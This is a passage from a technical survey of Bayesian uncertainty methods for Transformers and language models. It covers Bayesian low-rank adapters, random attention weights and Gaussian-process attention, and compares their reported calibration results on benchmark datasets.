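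IVON-LoRA learns a distribution over both A and B by training them with IVON instead of AdamW. As with full networks, the variances come from the optimiser's running estimate of curvature. In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (2024), Cong, Daheim and colleagues found that drawing the noise and updating the parameters took less than 1% of the time of each training step. Users must set the starting variance and the weight of the data in the objective, and the results depend on both. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) reports that IVON-LoRA outperformed AdamW, Laplace-LoRA and BLoB.

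### Making fewer quantities random

A rank-8 adapter is the sum of eight components, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. ScalaBL, the method of Samplawski and colleagues, keeps the columns and rows fixed and multiplies each component by a random factor:

W = W₀ + B·diag(s)·A

Each of the r entries of s has a learned mean and standard deviation, so a layer needs only 16 extra parameters at rank 8, whatever its width. The total for Qwen2.5-7B is 912, compared with about 1.6 million for BLoB. Prediction is no faster than with BLoB, because every draw still needs a full pass through the model.

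DALorRA (data-adaptive lower-rank adaptation) switches components on and off instead of rescaling them. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, write the change in the weight matrix as

BA → Σₖ zₖbₖaₖ

where bₖ is a column of B, aₖ is a row of A and zₖ is 0 or 1. The probability that zₖ equals 1 is the only extra number per component, which makes 520 for Llama-3.1-8B. Because an on/off switch has no useful gradient, training replaces it with a random value between 0 and 1. The result resembles Monte Carlo dropout with learned rates. Zhang and colleagues also tried dropping a fixed number of components at random, and even the best fixed number did worse than the learned probabilities.

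Fine-tuning with DALorRA took 60% to 72% as long as with ordinary LoRA. Zhang and colleagues attribute the speedup to the sparse masks, but the adapter holds less than 0.1% of the model's parameters, so switching off parts of it should save little computation. A difference in the code seems a more likely cause. Averaging ten draws made evaluation take six to eight times as long as with ordinary LoRA, compared with ten times as long for BLoB.

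Bayesian-LoRA, from Lin and colleagues, keeps every entry of A and B random but generates each matrix from a much smaller one:

A = T₁UT₂ + λ·noise

U is a random 9-by-9 matrix, T₁ and T₂ are projections computed from learned parameters, and λ sets the amount of extra noise. B has its own U. The idea comes from sparse Gaussian processes, which summarise a distribution over a large object with a few "inducing" variables. A normalising flow, which is a learned invertible function, transforms a Gaussian draw into U, giving U a more flexible distribution.

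The ELBO for Bayesian-LoRA includes two penalties: the divergence of the inducing matrices from their prior, and (D/2)(λ² − 1 − 2 log λ), where D is the number of entries in all the A and B matrices. Ordinary LoRA is the limiting case in which the inducing matrices are fixed and λ approaches zero. Training cannot settle there because the second penalty grows without bound as λ shrinks. On OpenBookQA, removing the flow cut accuracy from 81.6% to 79.0% but changed ECE only from 0.057 to 0.058, so the flow improved accuracy more than calibration.

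In all these designs, the distribution over the adapter is the same for every input, although its effect on the logits differs. *BaRA* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small network to compute, for each input, a distribution over the strength of each component.

The table summarises the seven main methods for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | How it finds the distribution | Extra trained numbers | Work per prediction |
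|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | Curvature, after training | None | One pass plus gradients |
| TFB | Search, after training | None | Ten passes |
| BLoB | Variational inference | 1.6 to 2.1 million | Ten passes |
| IVON-LoRA | Variational inference | One variance per adapter parameter, no more memory than AdamW | Ten passes |
| ScalaBL | Variational inference | 912 | Ten passes |
| Bayesian-LoRA | Variational inference | 420,000 | Four passes |
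| DALorRA | Variational inference | 520 | Ten passes |

### Results against ordinary LoRA

Nearly all the tests use the same six datasets. Two are different sizes of WinoGrande, in which the model picks the noun that a blank or pronoun refers to. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA contain school science questions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about passages of text. Training sets range from 640 examples to a few thousand. Confidence is the probability of the chosen answer token after the probabilities of the allowed answers are rescaled to sum to one.

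The figures below are averages over the six datasets, calculated from each paper's results. The Laplace-LoRA and BLoB figures come from later papers that used these methods as baselines.

| Comparison | Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Ordinary LoRA | 75.9% | 0.180 | 1.42 |
| | LoRA with temperature scaling | 75.7% | 0.064 | 0.60 |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 76.1% | 0.048 | 0.57 |
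| | BLoB | 77.6% | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| | Bayesian-LoRA | 78.0% | 0.050 | 0.56 |
| Samplawski and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary LoRA | 87.9% | 0.101 | 0.88 |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 86.6% | 0.155 | 0.47 |
| | BLoB | 88.0% | 0.037 | 0.29 |
| | ScalaBL | 87.6% | 0.040 | 0.30 |
| Cong and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Ordinary LoRA | 76.1% | 0.218 | 2.24 |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 75.7% | 0.073 | 0.65 |
| | IVON-LoRA | 77.8% | 0.106 | 1.11 |
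| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary LoRA | 85.1% | 0.121 | 0.73 |
| | DALorRA | 85.1% | 0.041 | 0.43 |

Apart from Laplace-LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B, every Bayesian adapter at least halved ECE. NLL fell sharply as well, and accuracy changed little in most cases.

Rows from different comparisons shouldn't be ranked against each other. The two results for ordinary LoRA on Llama-2-7B differ because Lin and colleagues stopped training early, while Cong and colleagues reported results at the end of training, when the adapter had overfitted more. Small gaps within a comparison also mean little. ARC-Challenge has only about 300 test questions, so chance alone can produce an ECE of about 0.02.

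Shi and colleagues applied TFB to ordinary LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 82.5%, ECE fell from 0.164 to 0.116, and NLL from 1.20 to 0.85. DALorRA and BLoB both gave larger improvements on the same model, but TFB needs no retraining.

Lin and colleagues state that Bayesian-LoRA reduces ECE by up to 84%. That figure comes from the smaller WinoGrande dataset, where ECE fell from 0.308 to 0.049. Across all six datasets, ECE fell by 40%, 42%, 65%, 72%, 84% and 88%, so a typical reduction is about two thirds. The 88% reduction, on the larger WinoGrande dataset, exceeds their stated maximum. They also state that NLL fell by up to 76%, a figure from a separate test on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On the four common-sense datasets other than WinoGrande, NLL fell by 30% to 53%.

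These percentages use uncorrected LoRA as the baseline. Temperature scaling alone lowered the average ECE from 0.180 to 0.064, nearly nine tenths of the reduction that the best Bayesian method achieved. On the smaller WinoGrande dataset, Bayesian-LoRA had a lower ECE than temperature scaling (0.049 against 0.128) but a worse NLL (0.79 against 0.68). On both ARC datasets, its ECE was higher than that of temperature scaling. Bayesian-LoRA also trained with label smoothing, which lowers confidence on its own and may explain some of the advantage over ordinary LoRA, unless the ordinary adapters used it too.

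The Bayesian adapters kept a modest advantage over temperature scaling on unfamiliar material. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. The average ECE was 0.36 for ordinary LoRA, 0.18 with temperature scaling and 0.15 with Bayesian-LoRA.

Larger models may gain less from these methods. When Samplawski and colleagues moved from Qwen2.5-7B to the 32-billion-parameter version, ordinary LoRA had an average ECE of only 0.051. ScalaBL lowered it to 0.044, an ensemble of three ordinary adapters to 0.041, and BLoB to 0.040. Laplace-LoRA ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor.

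The datasets also limit what the tests can show. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so on such data a Bayesian adapter mostly recalibrates a model that could already answer most of the questions. Nearly all the questions are also multiple choice. An exception is a test by Zhang and colleagues on TriviaQA, where Llama-3.1-8B wrote short answers and the agreement between draws served as its confidence. DALorRA and BLoB both had an AUROC of 0.82, and their ECEs were 0.052 and 0.045 respectively.

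### Noise that is too large or too small

One can check the amount of noise by running the model on labelled held-out examples, once with the noise off and once averaging about ten draws. If the noise is too small, the draws agree and averaging changes almost nothing. IVON-LoRA had this problem on the larger WinoGrande dataset. Turning the noise on changed accuracy from 76.6% to 76.4% and ECE from 0.230 to 0.214, so the model stayed badly overconfident. Its NLL was also slightly higher than ordinary LoRA's.

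If the noise is too large, accuracy falls. On ARC-Challenge, the noise lowered IVON-LoRA's accuracy from 69.9% to 66.3%, although ECE improved from 0.258 to 0.107 and NLL from 1.97 to 1.00. This trade is worthwhile if users need a reliable probability more than the right answer. Cong and colleagues suggest that ten draws may have been too few. If so, accuracy should recover with more draws.

Accuracy can also stay high when there is far too much noise. Laplace-LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B answered 95.3% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, compared with 95.6% for ordinary LoRA, but its ECE was 0.338, compared with 0.042. With so few wrong answers, most of that ECE must come from underconfidence, which comparing average confidence with accuracy would have revealed.

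The amount of noise is easy to adjust after training. Cong and colleagues multiplied the variances by a factor between 0 (no noise) and 1 (the learned amount). On most datasets, raising the factor made the model less accurate but lowered its NLL. A developer can pick the factor with the lowest NLL on held-out examples, but could just as well use those examples to fit a temperature instead.

TFB uses training examples to choose how much noise to add, which works poorly for an overfitted adapter. If the training NLL is 0.01, a tolerance of 0.3% lets it change by only 0.00003, so TFB can add very little noise. The results of Shi and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Starting from ordinary adapters, TFB lowered the average ECE only from 0.111 to 0.083 on the five datasets other than the smaller WinoGrande. Starting from the means of BLoB adapters, which had already trained with noise, it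 halved the average ECE over all six, from 0.091 to 0.044. But NLL fell by a similar proportion in both cases. Shi and colleagues recommend a larger tolerance for overfitted adapters.

Even when the average confidence is right, the noise may affect the wrong questions. The draws should disagree more on questions the model answers incorrectly than on those it answers correctly, as the members of an ensemble should.

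## Distributions over the attention weights

A Bayesian adapter usually has the same distribution over its parameters for every input. But some uncertainty depends on the input, because the network must determine which tokens are relevant to which. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the token "it" might give "trophy" an attention weight of 60% and "suitcase" 40%. Ordinary attention passes on only a single blend of the two values in those proportions. If the weights are random instead, repeated passes over the sentence produce different blends, and the averaged prediction is less confident when it depends on which noun gets more weight.

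### Doubt about relevance

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) treats the attention weights as probabilities. It assumes that one token is the source of the information that another token needs, and that each attention weight is the probability that a given token is that source. The attention output is then the expected value. The same weights also follow from Bayes' rule under certain assumptions. Suppose source j produces a query q from a Gaussian centred on its key kⱼ, with variance √d in every direction, and has a prior probability proportional to exp(‖kⱼ‖² / 2√d). Then

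P(j | q) ∝ exp(−‖q − kⱼ‖² / 2√d) · exp(‖kⱼ‖² / 2√d) ∝ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

which is ordinary softmax attention. This prior favours tokens with long keys for no obvious reason, so the derivation shows that attention can be read as Bayesian inference, but not that trained networks have sensible doubts about relevance.

Averaging the tokens' values discards any uncertainty in the attention weights. Two equally weighted tokens with values of 1 and −1 give an output of 0, and so does a single token with a value of 0 and all the weight. Later layers can't distinguish these cases. If a random draw changes the equal weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the first output becomes 0.2 while the second stays at 0.

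A draw of the attention weights applies to one input, while a draw of the parameters applies to every input. More training data narrows the posterior over parameters, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the distribution over attention weights, because a sentence can be ambiguous no matter how many others the network was trained on. Random attention therefore can't replace a posterior over parameters as a measure of what the network has not learned.

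### Ways to make the shares random

The most direct method adds Gaussian noise to the attention scores before the softmax. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) uses this method with a learned noise level. Adding the noise after the softmax can make the attention weights negative and stop them summing to one. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Bayesian Attention Modules* that this easily made training break down numerically.

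Their own method multiplies each unnormalised weight, exp(s) for a score s, by a positive random factor with mean 1 and then normalises the results. They tried two distributions for the factor:

lognormal: exp(σε − σ²/2), with ε from a standard Gaussian

Weibull: (−log(1 − u))^(1/k) / Γ(1 + 1/k), with u uniform between 0 and 1

Here Γ is the gamma function, which sets the mean to 1. In the lognormal version, normalising cancels the term −σ²/2, so the method is the same as adding Gaussian noise to the scores. In the Weibull version, the noise shrinks as k grows, and the method approaches ordinary attention. The factor has a standard deviation of 1 at k = 1 and 0.12 at k = 10.

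Fan and colleagues chose one k for the whole network, but Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks*, computed k separately for each pair of tokens. Their formula for k includes exp(s), so pairs with high scores tend to get less relative noise. Draws in one layer change the queries and keys of the next, which links the distributions across layers. To avoid numerical problems, they drew u only between 0.1 and 0.9, so the actual noise was narrower than the Weibull distribution in their training objective.

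Cinquin and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive shares that add up to one. Its parameters are the ordinary attention weights multiplied by a learned sharpness a. To sample from it, the network draws an independent gamma variable for each token and divides each by their sum. The mean shares are exactly the ordinary attention weights, and a share with mean m has standard deviation

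√(m(1 − m) / (a + 1))

For mean shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a sharpness of 10 gives the first share a standard deviation of 0.14, and a sharpness of 100 gives it 0.05. How much the output varies also depends on the tokens' values. If the three tokens have values of 1, −1 and 0, the average output is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.24 at a sharpness of 10. If all three values are 1, the output is always 1, however the attention is divided.

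### Training through random draws

Learning the noise by gradient descent requires computing how each draw would change if the distribution's parameters changed slightly. This is easy for the lognormal and Weibull versions because each draw is an explicit function of those parameters and a separate random number, as in Bayes by Backprop.

A gamma variable has no such simple formula, so Cinquin and colleagues use implicit gradients. If a draw z fell at the 50th percentile, the method asks how far z must move to stay there when the gamma parameter α changes. With F as the cumulative distribution and q as the density, the answer is

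dz/dα = −(∂F(z | α)/∂α) / q(z | α)

For example, the median is about 6.67 at α = 7 and 7.67 at α = 8, so the gradient for a draw at the median is about 1.

Training is much harder without usable gradients. Hard attention samples a single token, and its usual gradient estimates are very noisy. In Fan and colleagues' image captioning tests, hard attention scored 26.5 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions. Ordinary attention scored 32.2, and the Weibull version scored 32.8.

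The training objective is the ELBO, with the attention weights as the unknown quantity:

E_q[log p(y | x, S)] − λ · KL(q(S) ‖ p(S))

S stands for the weights before normalisation, and λ rises from a small value to 1 during training. The network computes q from the queries and keys, without using the answer y, so it can use the same q for prediction. The second term penalises attention that departs from the prior. Fan and colleagues compute the prior from the keys alone, so it represents how important each token is before any query is considered. In captioning, the prior marks the important parts of the picture before the network generates any words, and each new word's query then shifts attention from there.

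The prior for Dirichlet attention has the same mean shares as the attention, so the penalty applies only to the sharpness. Without the penalty, training could usually improve the fit by raising the sharpness until the noise vanished. The penalty is computed on the gamma variables rather than the shares. Suppose the prior has a sharpness of 10 and its gamma variables have the same scale as those of the posterior. With mean shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, raising the posterior's sharpness to 100 adds 69 to the penalty. Only 1.5 of this comes from the change in the distribution of the shares. The rest comes from the sum of the gamma variables, which normalisation removes, so the penalty can favour noisy attention much more strongly than a prior on the shares would.

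### Small Transformers trained from scratch

Cinquin and colleagues tested Gaussian and Dirichlet attention on the same four tasks they used to test distributions over parameters, and with the same tiny Transformers, which have a single head per block. In the input-dependent versions, the network computes the noise level from the input instead of learning a fixed one.

| Measure | Ordinary | Gaussian | Gaussian, input-dependent | Dirichlet | Dirichlet, input-dependent |
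|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First synthetic task, NLL | 26.21 | 26.16 | 26.18 | 22.04 | 25.24 |
| Second synthetic task, NLL | 26.57 | 26.37 | 25.33 | 24.84 | 26.26 |
| Part-of-speech, NLL | 3.71 | 3.97 | 4.09 | 3.97 | 3.86 |
| Part-of-speech, ECE | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| MNIST, NLL | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.084 | 0.105 | 0.096 |
| MNIST, ECE | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.028 |

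Random attention never caused the collapse seen with distributions over all the parameters. Even Dirichlet attention, the weaker of the two on MNIST, classified 97.4% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.9% for ordinary training. A likely reason is that randomly drawn attention weights are still positive and add up to one. A head's output is therefore always a weighted average of the values and stays within their range, whereas noise in the parameters has no such limit.

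The benefits were less consistent. Dirichlet attention greatly improved NLL on both synthetic tasks, left ECE on part-of-speech tagging close to the baseline, and worsened both measures on MNIST. Making the noise depend on the input didn't help reliably either. It improved Dirichlet attention on part-of-speech tagging and MNIST but worsened it on both synthetic tasks, and it clearly improved Gaussian attention only on the second synthetic task.

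The improvement on the first synthetic task may be due more to how the likelihood was calculated than to better forecasts. Each step of the sequence includes random noise with a variance of 0.5. If the NLL is summed over all 24 steps, Dirichlet attention's score of 22.04 is better than the average of about 25.7 expected from the true formula, which has a standard error of about 0.4 for a test set of 80 sequences. Yet Dirichlet attention estimated the variance much less accurately than ordinary training did (a mean squared error of 0.430 against 0.014). The second task doesn't have this problem, because its noise is much smaller and every method scores far worse than the best possible score.

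### Fine-tuned language models

Weibull attention needs few changes to a pretrained Transformer, because its random weights are centred on the ones the network already computes. Fan and colleagues used it to fine-tune ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on ten language datasets, and it raised scores on most of them, by up to two points. In a model that answers questions about images, it barely changed accuracy on ordinary images (67.0%, against 66.9% without it), but raised accuracy from 61.3% to 62.9% on image features with added noise.

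They evaluated uncertainty on those images with a score that counts how often the model was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. The score rose from 70.0 to 71.2 on ordinary images and from 65.3 to 66.8 on noisy ones. In a later comparison by Zhang, Fan and colleagues, the ordinary model did better on noisy images than it had in the earlier tests, and the same Weibull method raised accuracy by 0.4 points instead of 1.6. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on how well the ordinary model performs.

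Zhang, Fan and colleagues also measured ECE in their 2021 paper. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, and which ending suits a passage. They tested each model on the dataset it was trained on and on a different dataset for the same task. The table shows ECE averaged over the three tasks.

| Model and attention | Same dataset | Different dataset |
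|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 0.026 | 0.094 |
| BERT, Weibull with fixed k | 0.026 | 0.094 |
| BERT, layered Weibull | 0.018 | 0.081 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 0.020 | 0.084 |
| RoBERTa, Weibull with fixed k | 0.022 | 0.079 |
| RoBERTa, layered Weibull | 0.019 | 0.073 |

The layered version raised accuracy in all 12 tests and lowered ECE in 11 of them. In the other, RoBERTa's ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.026 on the dataset it was trained on for the first task. On datasets the models weren't trained on, where they were most overconfident, ECE fell by only about 13% on average. The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling. Most of the figures for ordinary attention come from an earlier paper, so differences in fine-tuning may explain some of the gain.

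It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from averaging predictions over random draws of the attention weights. For their accuracy tests, Zhang, Fan and colleagues replaced the random weights with their expected values, so each prediction took a single pass through the model. If they did the same when measuring ECE, the improvement came from training with noise, as it did for Xue and colleagues' speech models.

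### Sampling from a frozen network

Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026), in *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, propose a method that requires no training. For each query, it samples ν tokens using the attention weights as probabilities, then averages their values. With ν = 5, weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 might become 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The sampled weights have the same mean and covariance as weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with sharpness ν − 1, so the two methods add the same amount of noise to a single attention output.

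The only number to fit is ν, which Yadav and colleagues choose on held-out data so that the random changes in the forecast are about as large as the forecast's errors. They call the method probabilistic rather than Bayesian because it has no prior over the parameters. They suggest combining it with a weight-space method to capture epistemic uncertainty.

They tested it on ClimaX, a weather Transformer with 108 million parameters, by forecasting a pressure-related field three days ahead. Each method produced 19 forecasts. If these are calibrated, the actual outcome is equally likely to fall at any rank among them. The calibration error below measures how far the forecasts depart from this, and a correlation of 1 means perfect accuracy. "Scaled" means that the spread of the forecasts was multiplied by a single factor fitted on held-out data, much like temperature scaling. The widths for the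 first four methods were also measured after scaling.

| Method | Correlation | Calibration error | Calibration error, scaled | Interval width | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG, a posterior from training checkpoints | 0.969 | 0.225 | 0.068 | 1,040 | 28.6 hours |
| IVON | 0.939 | 0.238 | 0.106 | 1,409 | 14.1 hours |
| Dropout with input-dependent rates | 0.966 | 0.115 | 0.069 | 932 | 34.7 hours |
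| Random attention added in training | 0.784 | 0.186 | 0.041 | 2,453 | 33.0 hours |
| Sampling from frozen attention | 0.957 | 0.047 | not needed | 672 | 3 minutes |

The scaled column is the fairer comparison, since the frozen method also uses held-out data to fit ν. The frozen method still does better there than three of the four alternatives, and it takes a fraction of the preparation time. But its intervals are narrow partly because it underestimates uncertainty. Its 90% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes, while the scaled intervals of the other methods contain 92% to 93%. Sampling also reduces accuracy somewhat, since the unmodified network has a higher correlation, 0.968.

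Accuracy fell sharply when random attention, added during training, replaced the pretrained softmax with a different operation. The same method was competitive on eight small regression datasets, where Yadav and colleagues trained every network from scratch. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from disrupting what a pretrained network has learned, rather than from random attention itself.

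### Dropout inside attention

UAT-Lite applies Monte Carlo dropout to a pretrained classifier and uses the resulting variation to adjust its attention. Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, run the network ten times with dropout on. They define a token's uncertainty U as the standard deviation of its input vector across the passes so far, averaged over the vector's entries. Each attention score then becomes

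s̃ = s · exp(−λU)

where λ is a positive constant chosen on development data.

The formula doesn't always give less weight to unstable tokens, although Hossain and colleagues describe it that way. In the default version, U belongs to the attending token, so all its scores shrink by the same factor and its attention becomes more even. In another version, U belongs to the token being attended to, so a negative score moves up towards zero. If two tokens have scores of 1 and −1 and the second is unstable, multiplying its score by 0.8 raises its share of the attention from 12% to 14%.

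UAT-Lite was tested with a fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: judging whether a passage answers a question (SQuAD 2.0), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2).

| ECE | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| UAT-Lite | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
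| Temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| UAT-Lite with temperature scaling | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

UAT-Lite reduced average ECE by 10%, although the figure in the paper's abstract is about 20%. Plain dropout with the same number of passes did better on all three tasks, so there is no evidence here that adjusting the attention helped. Temperature scaling removed about two thirds of the error with almost no extra computation, while UAT-Lite made prediction 22.7 times slower. Adding UAT-Lite to temperature scaling slightly worsened the average ECE, although Hossain and colleagues present it as a complement.

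### Random units in the feed-forward layers

The feed-forward networks between attention layers can also produce random outputs. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) replaces their units with ones that compute a Gaussian from the input, draw from it and convert the draw into an output. A KL penalty keeps each Gaussian close to a learned prior. On about 20,000 story examples, a small language model with these units had a lower cross-entropy than an ordinary one (4.66 against 4.78) but a higher ECE (0.051 against 0.035). The ordinary model began to overfit after the third of five passes over the data, while the model with random units improved through all five, so the noise probably lowered cross-entropy by limiting overfitting. Nearly all the random activity was in the first of three layers. In a test with 2,000 examples, the random units improved ECE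 as well, from 0.060 to 0.044.

### Does the noise reach the answer?

Later computations can reduce attention noise by averaging it. If twelve heads contribute equally to a layer's output and their noise is independent, the noise in their average is only 29% as large as in one head. Training can also suppress most of the noise by concentrating the network's attention on one token, even if that token is the wrong one. At a Dirichlet sharpness of 10, a token's attention share has a standard deviation of 0.14 when its mean is 0.7, but only 0.03 when its mean is 0.99.

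This need not happen, since sampling with ν between 7 and 12 in the weather experiments produced variation about as large as the forecast errors. For language models, the best evidence comes from Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*. They left the attention weights unchanged but switched off a random 15% of the heads in one layer, repeated this forty times for each answer, and measured how much the predictions disagreed. Their four pretrained models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, far more than the other language models in this section.

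When Qwen3-4B answered simple questions about a short text, 16.0% of its confident answers were wrong. Discarding the half with the most disagreement lowered this to 5.6%, compared with 9.2% for discarding the half with the highest entropy. On trivia questions without a text, entropy worked slightly better (13.3% against 14.7%). Kim, Ji and colleagues expected this difference because a model answers trivia from facts stored mainly in its feed-forward layers, and doubt about which tokens are relevant is a poor guide to whether a stored fact is correct.

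Masking heads barely changed Llama-2-7B's predictions on the questions about a short text, and disagreement was equally close to zero for right and wrong answers. Anyone using random attention can check for this problem without labels by seeing whether predictions change between draws. If they do, it still takes labelled examples to tell whether they change more on wrong answers. The head-masking score only ranks answers, so it would need a separate correction to become a calibrated probability.

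No study described here pretrained a large language model with random attention. Cinquin and colleagues trained networks from scratch, but only tiny ones. Fan and colleagues and Zhang, Fan and colleagues added the noise to language models only during fine-tuning and left pretraining to future work. A network trained with this noise throughout pretraining might learn to reflect uncertainty about relevance in its predictions, or it might learn to cancel the noise's effect.

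## Gaussian processes over the outputs of attention blocks

Chen and Li's sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA) places Gaussian processes (GPs) over the outputs of attention blocks. This is meant to make the model's uncertainty depend directly on whether the training data contained similar inputs, which the noise in random attention weights does not.

In the original paper's tests on small networks, SGPA lowered calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. When two other groups tested SGPA on CIFAR-10, calibration error was again low, but accuracy was five to eight percentage points below that of an ordinary Transformer.

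### Kernels and inducing points

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel, K(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, and so determines which inputs should have similar outputs. A common choice is the RBF kernel:

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

With a length scale ℓ of 1, the covariance is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

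Suppose we observe outputs y at training inputs X, with Gaussian noise of variance σ². The function's value at a new input x then has

mean = K_xX (K_XX + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = K_xx − K_xX (K_XX + σ²I)⁻¹ K_Xx

where K_XX holds the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, and K_xX those between x and each training input. The second term of the variance is the uncertainty that the observations remove. If x is unlike every training input, K_xX is close to zero, and the variance returns to its value under the prior.

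With N training inputs, inverting K_XX takes on the order of N³ operations, or about 10¹⁴ for 50,000 images. A sparse Gaussian process avoids this by summarising the data with a small number M of inducing points. These are locations Z, together with a Gaussian distribution over the function's values there, with mean m and covariance S. Training adjusts Z, m and S to maximise the ELBO, and the prediction becomes

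mean = K_xZ K_ZZ⁻¹ m

variance = K_xx − K_xZ K_ZZ⁻¹ (K_ZZ − S) K_ZZ⁻¹ K_Zx

The number of operations falls to the order of NM² + M³. For 50,000 images and 100 inducing points, this is about 250,000 times fewer than before.

### Attention as the mean of a Gaussian process

In 2019, Tsai and colleagues proposed kernel attention, which replaces the softmax weights with kernel values. A token's output is then K_qk v, the sum of the value vectors v, each multiplied by the kernel value between the token's query and the corresponding key. These kernel values need not add up to one.

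Chen and Li noticed that this is the mean of a sparse Gaussian process in different notation. Let the queries be the inputs x and the keys the inducing locations Z, and define the values as v = K_kk⁻¹ m. The mean K_qk K_kk⁻¹ m then equals K_qk v, which is exactly the output of kernel attention. The matching variance requires only one new quantity, S:

variance = K_qq − K_qk K_kk⁻¹ (K_kk − S) K_kk⁻¹ K_kq

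With a single key, let k be its kernel value with the query, let K_qq and K_kk both be 1, and let S be 0.1. The mean is then k·v and the variance is 1 − 0.9k². If the query and key are similar, with k = 0.9, the variance is 0.27. If they are dissimilar, with k = 0.1, the variance is 0.99, almost the prior's value of 1, and the mean is close to zero. Softmax attention would output v in both cases, because its weights depend only on how the keys' scores compare with one another and always sum to 1.

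Unlike the variance produced by random attention weights, this variance does not depend on the values. But the derivation requires a symmetric kernel, K(a, b) = K(b, a), and a single matrix that produces both queries and keys. Ordinary Transformers meet neither condition, so the result applies only to a modified Transformer.

### Keys shared by all inputs

In self-attention, the variance can lose its dependence on distance. If one matrix produces both queries and keys, each token's query is identical to its key. Replacing q with k in the variance formula then cancels every term except S, so the variance is whatever the network sets it to.

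The keys change with every input, so the network has to compute a new S and invert a new K_kk each time. For an input of T tokens, the inversion takes on the order of T³ operations per head.

Chen and Li solved both problems with a second set of keys, called global keys, which training learns and which stay the same for every input. The variance uses only these:

variance = K_qq − K_qg K_gg⁻¹ (K_gg − S_g) K_gg⁻¹ K_gq

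The mean uses both the input's own keys, marked a, and the global ones:

mean = K_qa v_a + K_qg (v_g − K_gg⁻¹ K_ga v_a)

The last term subtracts the part of the input's contribution that the global keys can already express, so that part is not counted twice.

The global keys now serve as the training data, and a token unlike all of them gets a high variance. Their matrix K_gg is the same for every input, so inverting it once after training is enough. Ignoring constant factors, the main computation for a 512-token film review with 50 global keys per head falls from about 134 million operations to 13 million, compared with about 260,000 for ordinary attention.

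Adding global keys also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.4% to 77.9%.

Distance from the global keys is still an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is. The kernel compares vectors that earlier layers compute, so an unfamiliar image can get a low variance if its features in those layers overlap with those of familiar images. Chen and Li acknowledge that it is unclear how such a learned kernel measures similarity, and suggest adding a constraint that preserves distances between inputs.

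### From one layer to the next

Each head samples its output from a Gaussian with the computed mean and variance. The next layer takes this sample as its input, computes a new mean and variance, and samples again. A network built this way approximates a deep Gaussian process, in which the output of one random function is the input of another. For each prediction, Chen and Li average ten passes through the whole network. To save time, they sample each token's noise independently.

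The training objective adds up the divergences of all the heads in all the layers:

ELBO = E[log p(y | F)] − Σ_layers Σ_heads E[KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))]

F is the output of the last attention block, and u is a head's function values at its inducing points, which include the input's own keys. The CIFAR-10 network has five layers with four heads each, so there are 20 divergence terms, one for each head. Training estimates the evidence lower bound (ELBO) from a single sample per input.

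The method treats the projection matrices and feed-forward networks as kernel hyperparameters. It gives them no distribution and no divergence penalty, so they are not directly subject to the penalty that leaves most parameters unused in mean-field networks. But the method also ignores uncertainty about these parameters, which make up most of the network.

### The original tests

Chen and Li trained small Transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two text datasets, IMDB (film reviews to classify as positive or negative) and CoLA (sentences to classify as grammatically acceptable or not). The image networks had five or six attention layers, the CoLA network had two, and the IMDB network had one.

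The ordinary networks, except those marked softmax in the table, also used kernel attention, so the comparison isolates the effect of the variance. The other methods were temperature scaling, mean-field inference over the parameters, Monte Carlo dropout, a Laplace approximation for the final layer, and SNGP, which puts a Gaussian process on the final layer only.

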